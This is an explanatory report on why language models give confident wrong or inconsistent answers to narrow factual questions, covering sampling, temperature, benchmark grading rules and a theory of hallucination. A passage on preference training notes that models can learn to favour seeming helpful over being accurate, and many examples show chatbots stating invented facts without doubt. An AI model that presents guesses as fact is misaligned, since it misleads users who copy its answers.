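# Confident Errors and Inconsistent Answers from Language Models on Narrow Factual Questions

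## Base models, chat-tuned models and the errors they make

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models, and many people ask them factual questions. They are rarely wrong about facts that appear all over the web, such as the capital of a country. They are wrong much more often about obscure dates, people and places, and their wrong answers tend to sound just like their right ones. A user who repeats the question may get a different wrong answer, and a model will sometimes answer yes to two questions when yes can be correct for only one of them.

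### How a model produces text

Models work on tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, uses the example of a text that begins "The study found that". A model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

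Developers train a base model to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and encyclopedia articles. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the penalty.

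OpenAI's company article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that a model in pretraining is trained only on examples of fluent text, with no statements labelled true or false. Whatever its parameters hold about a town's founding year is there because it helped to predict text about the town. When the model answers from memory, it therefore produces likely text rather than looking up the answer in a store of facts, and the true statement is often, but not always, the likely one.

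### From base model to chatbot

A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the continuation may be an answer or another question, since many web pages list questions one after another.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with one unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a chat-tuned model, replied in two sentences that Bush was president and gave the dates of his two terms. Both models named the right president, but the base model went on to imitate the kind of web page where the sentence might appear, while the chat-tuned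 model treated the words as a request from a person and stopped once it had answered.

Chat-tuned models are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. This training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from examples that pair an instruction with a good response. Special markers show where the user's words end and the reply begins. People wrote roughly 13,000 such examples for InstructGPT, an early system of this kind. Developers now often use millions, many of them machine-written.

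Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, while preference training uses human comparisons between responses. Annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would like a given response. The reward model then scores the language model's responses, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to favour responses that score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Lambert stresses that preference training also shows the model what to avoid, and that it works on whole responses, whereas instruction tuning works token by token.

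*Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate base models, lists truthfulness alongside helpfulness and honesty as qualities annotators may look for. But an annotator who cannot check an obscure date can still prefer the answer that reads better, and Barolo warns that preference training can favour seeming helpful over being accurate. Measuring how much this affects factual errors requires comparing the same model before and after tuning.

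Many current chatbots also write out their reasoning before they reply. Developers encourage this with further training that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. Developers who build on some models can no longer turn this reasoning off, including on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

### Why the same question gets different answers

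The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the system then chooses one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Most systems instead sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. Two runs of the same question can therefore differ at any token, and since each new token depends on the ones before it, a small early difference can lead to a quite different answer.

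A setting called temperature controls how loaded the die is. If a candidate has probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the system draws it with probability

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A model asked when settlers founded an imaginary town might give 50% probability to 1848, 30% to 1852, the correct year, and 20% to 1861. (Real models may split a year into several tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.) At temperature 1, these probabilities stay the same. At temperature 0.5, 1848 rises to about 66% and 1852 falls to about 24%. At temperature 2, the probabilities move closer together, to about 42%, 32% and 26%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of 1848 approaches 100%.

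Actual outputs follow the same pattern. In the University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), a model asked to name a cat three times at temperature 0.2 answered "Sir Whiskerflame" each time, twice adding "von Purrington". In NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a sentence about a sunny sky is completed at temperature 2.0, and the sky becomes a peculiar shade of chartreuse.

Low temperature makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate. In the case of the town it lowers accuracy, because the model's most probable year is wrong. Greedy decoding returns that year every time, while ordinary sampling returns the right one about three times in ten. A user who sees the same date on five tries has learned which date the model is most likely to give, but may have learned little about the town.

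Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers in practice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a chat-tuned Qwen model and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The paper traces the variation to the way servers process requests in batches. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the totals and can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. When the team rewrote the code so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

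Most people who use a chatbot can't control any of this, so some variation between answers is part of using one. Even developers are losing the temperature setting on some models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request to change it from the default returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.

### Confident errors, abstention and calibration

A model must answer a closed-book question from memory, without web search or documents. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami instead of the actual winner, Jon Fosse.

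Narrow trivia are specific facts that few documents state, like the founding year of a small town, whereas a famous fact such as a Nobel Prize appears on thousands of pages. The examples in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) include death dates that appear in a single obituary and details from the notes of a town meeting. The article also presents a theory of why models have trouble with such facts.

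The article opens with a demonstration from 11 November 2025, when the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. None searched the web, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said the letters most commonly stood for "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a closed-end fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A diagram in the article gives "Production Guild of Great Britain" and "I don't know" as better responses.

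Each of the three replies is a confident error, a wrong answer worded without any expression of doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, which is easier to check than what goes on inside a model. ChatGPT's reply is the nearest to a borderline case, because it began by noting that the letters can mean different things in different contexts. But that caution about acronyms gives the reader no reason to doubt that "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" exists.

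A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". An answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1848" falls between abstention and flat assertion, because it gives a date but warns the reader to check it. An abstention leaves the user without an answer but does no other harm, whereas a user can copy a confident error into an essay or a family history.

Confidence can also be expressed as a number. Calibration is how closely that number matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer. If it is well calibrated, about 80 of the answers are right. If only 55 are right, the model is overconfident, and if 97 are right, it is underconfident. Kalai and colleagues, in *Nature*, use the older comparison with a weather forecaster, whose forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30%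 forecast, and likewise for every other percentage.

A model can be well calibrated and still have low accuracy, the share of all questions that it answers correctly. If it makes 100 guesses with 10% confidence in each and gets 10 right, it is perfectly calibrated but gets 90 wrong. Such a model could still be useful if it told the reader that its confidence was 10%, but usually it does not. In the example of the town, the model gave 1848 a probability of 50%, but once the system has picked that year, the reply may read "Settlers founded the town in 1848", the same words it would have used at 99%. Researchers can sometimes recover the probability by reading the token probabilities directly or by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but a person reading a single reply cannot see it.

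### False, vague and inconsistent answers

Users complain that a model's answers are unreliable when they are false, too vague to use, or inconsistent with one another. An answer can have more than one of these faults, but each requires a different check.

Checking for falsehood requires knowing the truth, or at least having a reference answer that a grader (a person or another model) treats as correct. Longer replies are harder to check because they make several claims. In the Nobel example of Liu and colleagues, the imaginary reply makes a false claim, then correctly describes Murakami's novels as explorations of alienation.

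Vague answers are less specific than the question requires, or avoid committing to any answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* article, contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date. The vaguer reply is much more likely to be true but may be useless, depending on why the user wanted the date. Vagueness is also distinct from doubt, since "Sometime in autumn" expresses no uncertainty and a precise answer can express it, as in "September 30, though I could be wrong."

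Comparing a model's answers with each other can reveal inconsistency even when the correct answer is unknown. In a test reported in the same preprint, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. A person has one birthday, so at least two of those dates had to be wrong. All three were, since his birthday is in autumn.

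Contradictory answers to a pair of yes-or-no questions show the same fault. If a model answers yes to both "Did settlers found the town before 1850?" and "Did settlers found the town in 1850 or later?", one of the answers is wrong regardless of what the records show.

A model can be consistent and still wrong, as when it answers 1848 every time in the imaginary town example. Answers can also differ in how specific they are without being inconsistent. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct for Feynman's birthplace, because Queens is part of the city. The PGGB replies were false, but they were not inconsistent in the sense used here, because they came from three separate models and one set of initials can have several meanings.

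For the imaginary town, with its true founding year of 1852, the labels come out like this:

| Reply to "When did settlers found the town?" | Label |
|---|---|
| "1848." | False, and a confident error |
| "1848, but I'm not sure." | False, with doubt expressed |
| "In the nineteenth century." | True but vague |
| "I don't know." | Abstention |
| "1852." and, on a second attempt, "1848." | Inconsistent; one of the two is right |

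Researchers often call some or all of these errors "hallucinations", a word with no agreed meaning. Liu and colleagues trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to mean a fluent statement that is false about the world. These meanings can conflict. If a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model given the passage replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a summarisation researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who works on factual questions might call it correct.

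The definitions also differ on whether a hallucination must be confident. OpenAI's article first describes cases in which a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", but later defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, without mentioning confidence. Kim and colleagues audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

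Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore count different things, and a lower rate in one study does not necessarily mean a more reliable model. From here on, this report uses "hallucination" only to name a measure that a particular source defines.

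## How graders label inaccurate, vague and inconsistent answers

A model's error rate depends on the rules researchers write for labeling its replies. Most rules give the same label to a reply that exactly matches the reference answer. They differ on replies that are rounded, incomplete or hedged, and on replies that contain both a right answer and a wrong one. The same replies can therefore get different scores under different rules.

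### Human judges and exact answers

Researchers met these problems long before there were chatbots. In 2002 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a test in which computer programs answered 500 factual questions from about a million news articles. It was part of TREC, a series of workshops on text search. Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003), describes the four labels that human assessors could give. A response was right if it consisted of a correct answer and nothing else, and if the article that the program cited supported it. It was inexact if it included extra words or left out part of the answer, and unsupported if the answer was correct but the cited article did not back it up. Everything else was wrong, and only right responses counted towards the score. (Closed-book tests have no use for "unsupported", since the model cites no document.)

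The requirement that answers be exact was new that year. Assessors had previously accepted any snippet of text that contained the answer. For a question asking which US river is called Big Muddy, they had accepted "the Mississippi", but also a jumble of words that began with "Mud Island", ended with "Memphis" and had "Mississippi" in between.

Three assessors judged each response separately, and they disagreed about 1,886 of the 15,948 responses, or 11.8%. This rate understates the difficulty of the task because most responses were obviously wrong. At least one assessor chose a label other than "wrong" for 3,725 responses, and the three disagreed about half of those. A third of the disagreements were between "right" and "inexact". Asked for the name of Tom Cruise's wife, some assessors accepted "Kidman" while others required "Nicole Kidman", and some rejected "actress Nicole Kidman" because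 it said too much. When the correct date was 20 April 1999, they disagreed about whether 19 April was wrong or inexact.

These disputes had little effect on the ranking of the programs. Voorhees ranked them by their number of right answers, using one assessor's labels at a time. On average, these rankings had a correlation of 0.945 with the ranking from the final labels, where 1 means the same order. Such labels can show which of two systems is clearly better, but the exact percentage of right answers depends somewhat on the assessor.

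### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

Recent tests mostly use a model to grade answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with short answers. About a third of the answers are dates. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

The team tried to prevent grading disputes by requiring each question to have a single answer that would not change over time. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. They had to ask for the city or the company instead. Similarly, they had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". The writer supplied a web page that supported the answer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the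 team kept the question only if the two answers matched.

Writers also looked at four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one reply was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore hard by design, and a model's error rate on it is a poor predictor of its error rate on everyday questions.

The grader, a ChatGPT model, reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and picks one of three labels. A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. It is not attempted if it leaves out some or all of the reference answer but doesn't contradict it. For example, Wout Weghorst is the reference answer to a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A reply that names Weghorst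 but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect.

Graders have no separate label for vague answers and usually mark them "not attempted", as they do abstentions. If the reference answer for a paper's citation count is "120k", then "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" is not attempted. Hedging a wrong name doesn't change the label in this way, so a reply that one of Obama's children may be called James is still incorrect. Incomplete answers can receive either label. If the question asks for the names of Obama's children, "Malia" alone is incorrect, but a reply that gives her name and admits to not knowing the other is not attempted.

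The grader's instructions require a numerical reply to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer is "120k", then "115k" passes because it rounds to 120k, and "113k" fails. But another example in the same instructions accepts "1.75" as the height in metres of a man who is 1.73 m tall. That example is meant to show that a reply may leave out the unit, but a grader could easily conclude from it that near misses are acceptable.

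Later projects have kept the three labels but changed the rules for assigning them. *Cortex* (2026) uses much shorter grading instructions for SimpleQA, which label an incomplete answer "incorrect" and an answer too vague to make a factual claim "not attempted". A reply that gives only the year when the question asks for a full date could get either label. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) labels a reply "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer, even if the reply later resolves the contradiction.

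### Credit for true but less specific answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, added a fourth label, "partially correct", for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. One question is how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off when burned, in millions of British thermal units to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. The reply "25" is labelled "partially correct" and "28.0" is labelled "incorrect". If the model replies that it is not certain of the value, the label is "not attempted". A partially correct answer does not change the net score.

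Partial and full credit are hard to distinguish, and the grading instructions are inconsistent about them. For a question about a version of the NumPy software library, the reference answer is "1.5.0". The answer "1.5" is graded incorrect because it is incomplete, although it seems to fit the definition of a partially correct answer. Answers with too much detail are also graded inconsistently. If a company's profit was 28 million dollars, "28.1 million" is partially correct, yet "100.2 million" is fully correct for earnings of "100 million". The instructions also repeat SimpleQA's example of the man's height.

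Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduce GRANOLA QA in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* to grade answers on specificity as well as accuracy. Each question has a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. For the location of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the list might run from the Barbican Centre to London to the UK. A reply counts as accurate if it matches any answer on the list. It also receives an informativeness score of $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$, where $i$ is the position of the most specific answer it matches and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the credit falls. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "the Barbican Centre" scores 1, "London" about 0.61 and "the UK" about 0.37.

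When asked for the economist Mark Bils's date of birth, ChatGPT gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 on different attempts. He was born on 1 December 1958, so all three answers are wrong, but each has the right year. An answer of just "1958" would have been correct, but most grading schemes would give it no credit.

The team applied the method to 12,452 questions, using a model to write the less specific answers. In a hand check of 124 questions, every added answer was true, but some were useless. For example, the answers listed for which music label represents the singer Sarah Buxton included "a music label". Less specific answers are also easier to guess, such as "Russia" for the birthplace of a person with a Russian-sounding name.

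Software that compares wording is a poor substitute for such a list. On a similarity measure called BLEURT, the average score was 0.83 for answers that matched the most specific reference answer, but 0.28 for true but less specific answers, barely above the 0.26 for answers that matched nothing on the list.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) also scores truth and informativeness separately, but it uses human evaluators, who do not know which model wrote an answer. They choose among 13 descriptions, each with a preset truth score. "Mostly true", for instance, scores 0.9, and answers scoring at least 0.5 count as truthful. A second set of descriptions covers informativeness. Its example of a qualified answer is that humans perhaps use 10% of their brains, but the speaker isn't sure. This answer scores 0.7 for informativeness even though the 10% figure is a myth.

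### Cautious and partly wrong answers

SimpleQA's three labels don't separate confident errors from wrong answers that express doubt, since both are labelled incorrect. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) does separate them. Human annotators labelled 17 models' replies to its 827 Arabic questions, marking a reply as a factual hallucination if it presented a false claim as fact. A wrong answer that expresses uncertainty is an error but not a hallucination, and "I don't know" is not a hallucination either. Attributing a claim to others does not count as caution, so a false claim introduced with a phrase such as "many people believe" is still a hallucination.

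If the main answer is right but the model adds a false detail, the annotator still labels the reply as no hallucination and marks the false words separately. SimpleQA's grader may miss such details because it is given only the reference answer to check against. It can catch a false detail only if the detail conflicts with that answer or the grader happens to have the correct information.

### Replies that confuse a model grader

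Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for replies that SimpleQA's grader labeled inconsistently. They collected replies from several models and had the grader label each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0, so that doubtful cases would receive different labels on different runs. Then they read the replies with the most disagreement. This method finds cases that the grader labels inconsistently, but not ones that it gets wrong every time. It also does not show how common such cases are.

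Extra detail caused some problems. When asked who was governor of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he stayed in office until May 1950, which reads like a correction of the end date in the question.

The grader also labeled nearly correct numbers inconsistently. According to the reference answer, the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913. A model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. The rule about significant figures does not determine whether that answer is correct, because 180 rounds to 200 at one significant figure but not at two, and "200" does not show how many of its digits are significant.

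Other replies left it unclear whether the model had answered. In one, the model said it could find no Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán born in 1988, and offered possible explanations. In another, the model was asked how long the character Burt had worked in his department in the television series *Severance*, and it replied that the series never gives an exact number. The reference answer is seven years. If that is right, the model made a false claim about the series, even though its reply reads like a refusal to answer.

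The team rewrote the grader's instructions, lengthening them from 963 words to 1,124. The grader now judges only the part of a reply that answers the question, and it has more examples of non-answers. A reply may mention several candidates as long as it settles on one, which the grader then judges. If a reply lists guesses without choosing one, the grader labels it "not attempted", whereas the original SimpleQA labeled it "incorrect".

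The team replaced the rule about significant figures with a range written into each numerical reference answer. There were 8,282 UN Volunteers in 2019, and the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Of 201 numerical answers, 89 still required an exact match, and most of these were small counts. Another 84 allowed about 1% either way, 12 very large numbers allowed about 5%, and the other 16 were identifiers, codes or mistakes. The ranges can be generous, and a reply to a question about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 can be wrong by 100,000 and still be graded correct. The change to ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions by about two points.

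### One question under four schemes

The coal coke question shows how much an answer's label depends on the grading rules. Jackson and colleagues give AA-Omniscience's labels for the exact, rounded, wrong and abstaining replies. The other labels follow from each scheme's written rules, assuming SimpleQA Verified would accept answers within 1% of the correct figure.

| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience | HalluScore |
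|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct | Correct | Correct | No hallucination |
| "25" | Incorrect | Correct | Partially correct | No rule |
| "28.0" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| "I don't know the exact value, but it could be 28.0." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Not attempted | No hallucination |
| "I don't know." | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted | No hallucination |
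| "Coal coke gives 24.8. The answer is therefore 28.0." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Hallucination |

The labels vary most for the rounded reply, 25. It fails in SimpleQA because it doesn't match 24.8 to the last figure. It passes in SimpleQA Verified because it falls within the accepted 1% range, about 24.55 to 25.05, even though the question asks for one decimal place. HalluScore has no rule about rounding, so the annotator must decide whether 25 contradicts the facts.

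Both versions of SimpleQA count the hedged reply as incorrect because it offers a wrong figure. AA-Omniscience's instructions give a similar example, in which a model replies that it does not know who devised a thought experiment and then suggests two names. They label that reply "not attempted" because of the admission. HalluScore does not penalize the hedged reply because it does not present 28.0 as fact.

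HalluScore gives "24.8" and "I don't know" the same label because it records only whether a reply makes false claims. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero despite being useless. All four schemes give the self-contradictory reply the same label as a plain "28.0", so the labels don't show that the model also gave the right figure.

### Errors in the reference answers

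Even a grader that follows its rules will mislabel a reply if the reference answer is wrong. To estimate how often this happens in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. The team checked these 56 and found that 15 were right, seven were incomplete and six contradicted the source that the person had cited. The remaining 28 were due to faults in the questions or reference answers, so the team estimated SimpleQA's error rate at about 3%.

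Some of the faults were in the historical record. Two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year has two right answers.

When Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, they removed many because they shared a source or were near-duplicates. These included many of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They then compared the sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and removed another 145, about 12%, because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. This does not necessarily contradict the 3% estimate, because the team had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a faulty reference answer makes models appear to get a question wrong.

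Reference answers can also be true but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied answers from five systems to questions in two older collections. Human annotators looked up the facts without seeing the reference answers. The paper estimates that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, whereas only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. This problem should be less common in SimpleQA, because its writers had to ask questions with only one answer.

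The same paper proposes a grader that accepts any answer matching a reference answer and otherwise checks Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so that the answer being graded cannot bias the search towards supporting evidence. Averaged over correct and incorrect answers, its error was 0.077, against 0.112 for the best grader that saw only the reference answers. It did better on correct answers (0.082 against 0.198) but worse on incorrect ones (0.073 against 0.027).

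### How often model graders agree with people

Model graders can agree almost completely with people about answers to short factual questions. Wei and colleagues read 300 of their grader's labels and disagreed with two, though they did not call this a formal study. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model grader and a human annotator agreed on 98.0% of replies to questions with one answer and 99.3% of replies to questions with several.

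Agreement was lower in other tests. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests little-known facts, compared GPT-5.6 Sol's labels with those of three graduate students and found agreement of 90% to 93%, depending on which model had written the replies. *ListQA* (2026), whose questions call for lists, found 92.8% agreement over 3,313 items.

Percentages like these include agreement by luck. If both graders label most replies correct, they will often agree even if neither has read them. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa,

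$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same proportions of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It ranged from 0.815 to 0.877 in *Blind Men and the Elephant* and was 0.793 in *ListQA*.

Human graders can agree with each other more closely than a model grader agrees with them. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two of the researchers graded 235 replies and agreed on 95.7% of them. The model grader agreed with one researcher on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%.

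Whether a grader wrongly rejects answers or wrongly accepts them matters as much as how often it errs. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model grader with people on legal questions and found 88.3% agreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.74. The grader rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in only 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the reference answer. The grader marked 37.9% of all answers incorrect, so people would have accepted more than a quarter of the answers it rejected. Feng and colleagues found a similar share, 30%, but mainly because the reference answers were incomplete.

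Some model graders are too strict, but the one in *Blind Men and the Elephant* was more generous than the students, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. It ranked the four models in the same order as the students did. The choice of grader may therefore explain a gap of a point or two between models, but almost certainly not a gap of 20 points.

Vague answers are also among the hardest to grade consistently. When Feng and colleagues ran four earlier graders a second time, the labels for partial or less specific answers changed most, along with "cannot judge". Decisions about whether an answer was right or wrong, or whether the model had answered at all, were much more stable.

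### Inconsistency between answers and within one

A grader with a reference answer can judge whether a single reply is inaccurate or vague, but needs at least two replies to detect most inconsistencies.

In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had models write a second version of what they had already written. ChatGPT began a description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman by writing that he was born on 15 August 1955. The researchers gave it the opening of the description again, without the date, and asked for a sentence about his birth. It wrote that he was born in 1960. The researchers then used another model call to check whether the two sentences could both be true.

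Such a comparison needs no reference answer, which is useful for narrow trivia because answers can be hard to check. The researchers could not check 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions against text they found online. However, a contradiction does not show which sentence is false, and both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's cases. Tests with reversed yes-or-no questions rely on the same logic.

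Sometimes a model contradicts itself within one reply. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for such cases in a benchmark of questions about images. The grader must point to two passages, A and B, whose claims concern the same thing under the same conditions and cannot both be true. The reply must not retract either claim. In one example, the reply identifies an artefact as a bronze *zun*, a wine vessel, but gives "bronze *ding*", a cauldron, as its final answer. The last reply in the coal coke table would also qualify, with 24.8 as passage A and 28.0 as passage B.

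The rule does not count a reply as contradictory if the model withdraws its first claim or chooses between two candidates. Hedged alternatives are also allowed, so a reply may date an object to the late Shang dynasty and add that early Western Zhou is possible.

Even with these instructions, graders judge contradictions less accurately than more visible faults such as repetition. The researchers tested five candidate graders on 2,500 replies that people had already labelled, many of them difficult cases. One grader, Hy3, found about 70% of the contradictions that people had marked, but people agreed with only 49% of those it flagged. For repetition, the figures were 81% and 84%. The team chose a different model, Seed-2.0-Pro, which did best on contradictions when it was also given the images.

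## Theory of why models guess at rare facts

A language model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never write a falsehood, and neither would one that only recited passages from an error-free library. A theory of confident errors therefore has to explain why ordinary training does not produce such models.

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to errors about facts that follow no pattern, even when the training text contains no mistakes. They add that developers have little reason to remove those errors because most benchmarks give more credit for guessing than for abstaining. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) instead attributes the errors to a shortage of memory.

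### Recognising true statements and writing them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to label each test item as valid or as an error. Half of the items are true statements from the same source as the training text, and half are false statements picked at random.

Any language model can do this task, because it already assigns a probability to every text. One sets a cut-off and accepts the statements whose probability is above it. By Theorem 1 of the article, a calibrated model that often mislabels statements in this test must also often write false ones:

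$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $V$ is the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of texts in each. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- $p$ is the probability distribution of the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and $\hat p$ is the model's distribution.
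- $\mathrm{err}$ is $\hat p(E)$, the chance that a text written by the model is false.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the chance that the model mislabels an item in the Is-It-Valid test, with the cut-off at $1/|E|$.
- $\delta$ is $|\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off. It measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from counting the mislabelled items. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, and the model accepts it only if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The model therefore writes each false statement it accepts more than twice as often as that statement appears in the test.

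Now suppose the model rejects some true statements, meaning that it gives each one a probability no higher than the cut-off of $1/|E|$. If the model is calibrated, the share of its output below the cut-off equals the share of the training text that these statements account for. There are no more than $|V|$ valid texts, so those below the cut-off make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's total output, and the rest of the output below the cut-off is false.

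The theorem's lower bound can be close to the actual error rate. For example, a model that has no information about a person's birthday and cannot abstain gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. Since $|V|/|E|$ is 1/364 and $\delta$ is 0, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 363/364. The actual rate is 364/365.

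A second theorem, for questions and answers, has the same form but replaces $|V|/|E|$ with the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question.

### Why the theorem needs calibration

Without $\delta$, the theorem would be false, since a model that always abstains makes no errors. Suppose the training text always gives the person's birthday, while the model always writes "I don't know". The set $T$ then contains only that reply, which has a probability of 1 in the model and 0 in the training text. So $\delta$ is 1, the right-hand side is negative, and an error rate of zero is consistent with the theorem.

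Such a model would be very bad at predicting its training text, which pretraining penalises. Suppose a model gave the texts in $T$ too much probability in total. Scaling all those probabilities down slightly, and the others up to compensate, would reduce the training penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the penalty under this adjustment is equal in size to $\delta$. The slope is zero at a minimum of the penalty, so $\delta$ should end up close to zero in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment.

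This is a weak kind of calibration, because a model that had learned nothing about the language and gave every text the same probability would also have a $\delta$ of zero. One can estimate $\delta$ without knowing which statements are true, by comparing how often training texts and the model's own texts fall above the cut-off.

Kalai and colleagues write in the preprint that such errors are inevitable only for base models, because the theorem depends on calibration. A program that looked up the answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no such errors. Chat tuning can move a model away from calibration, so the bound does not automatically apply to a chatbot.

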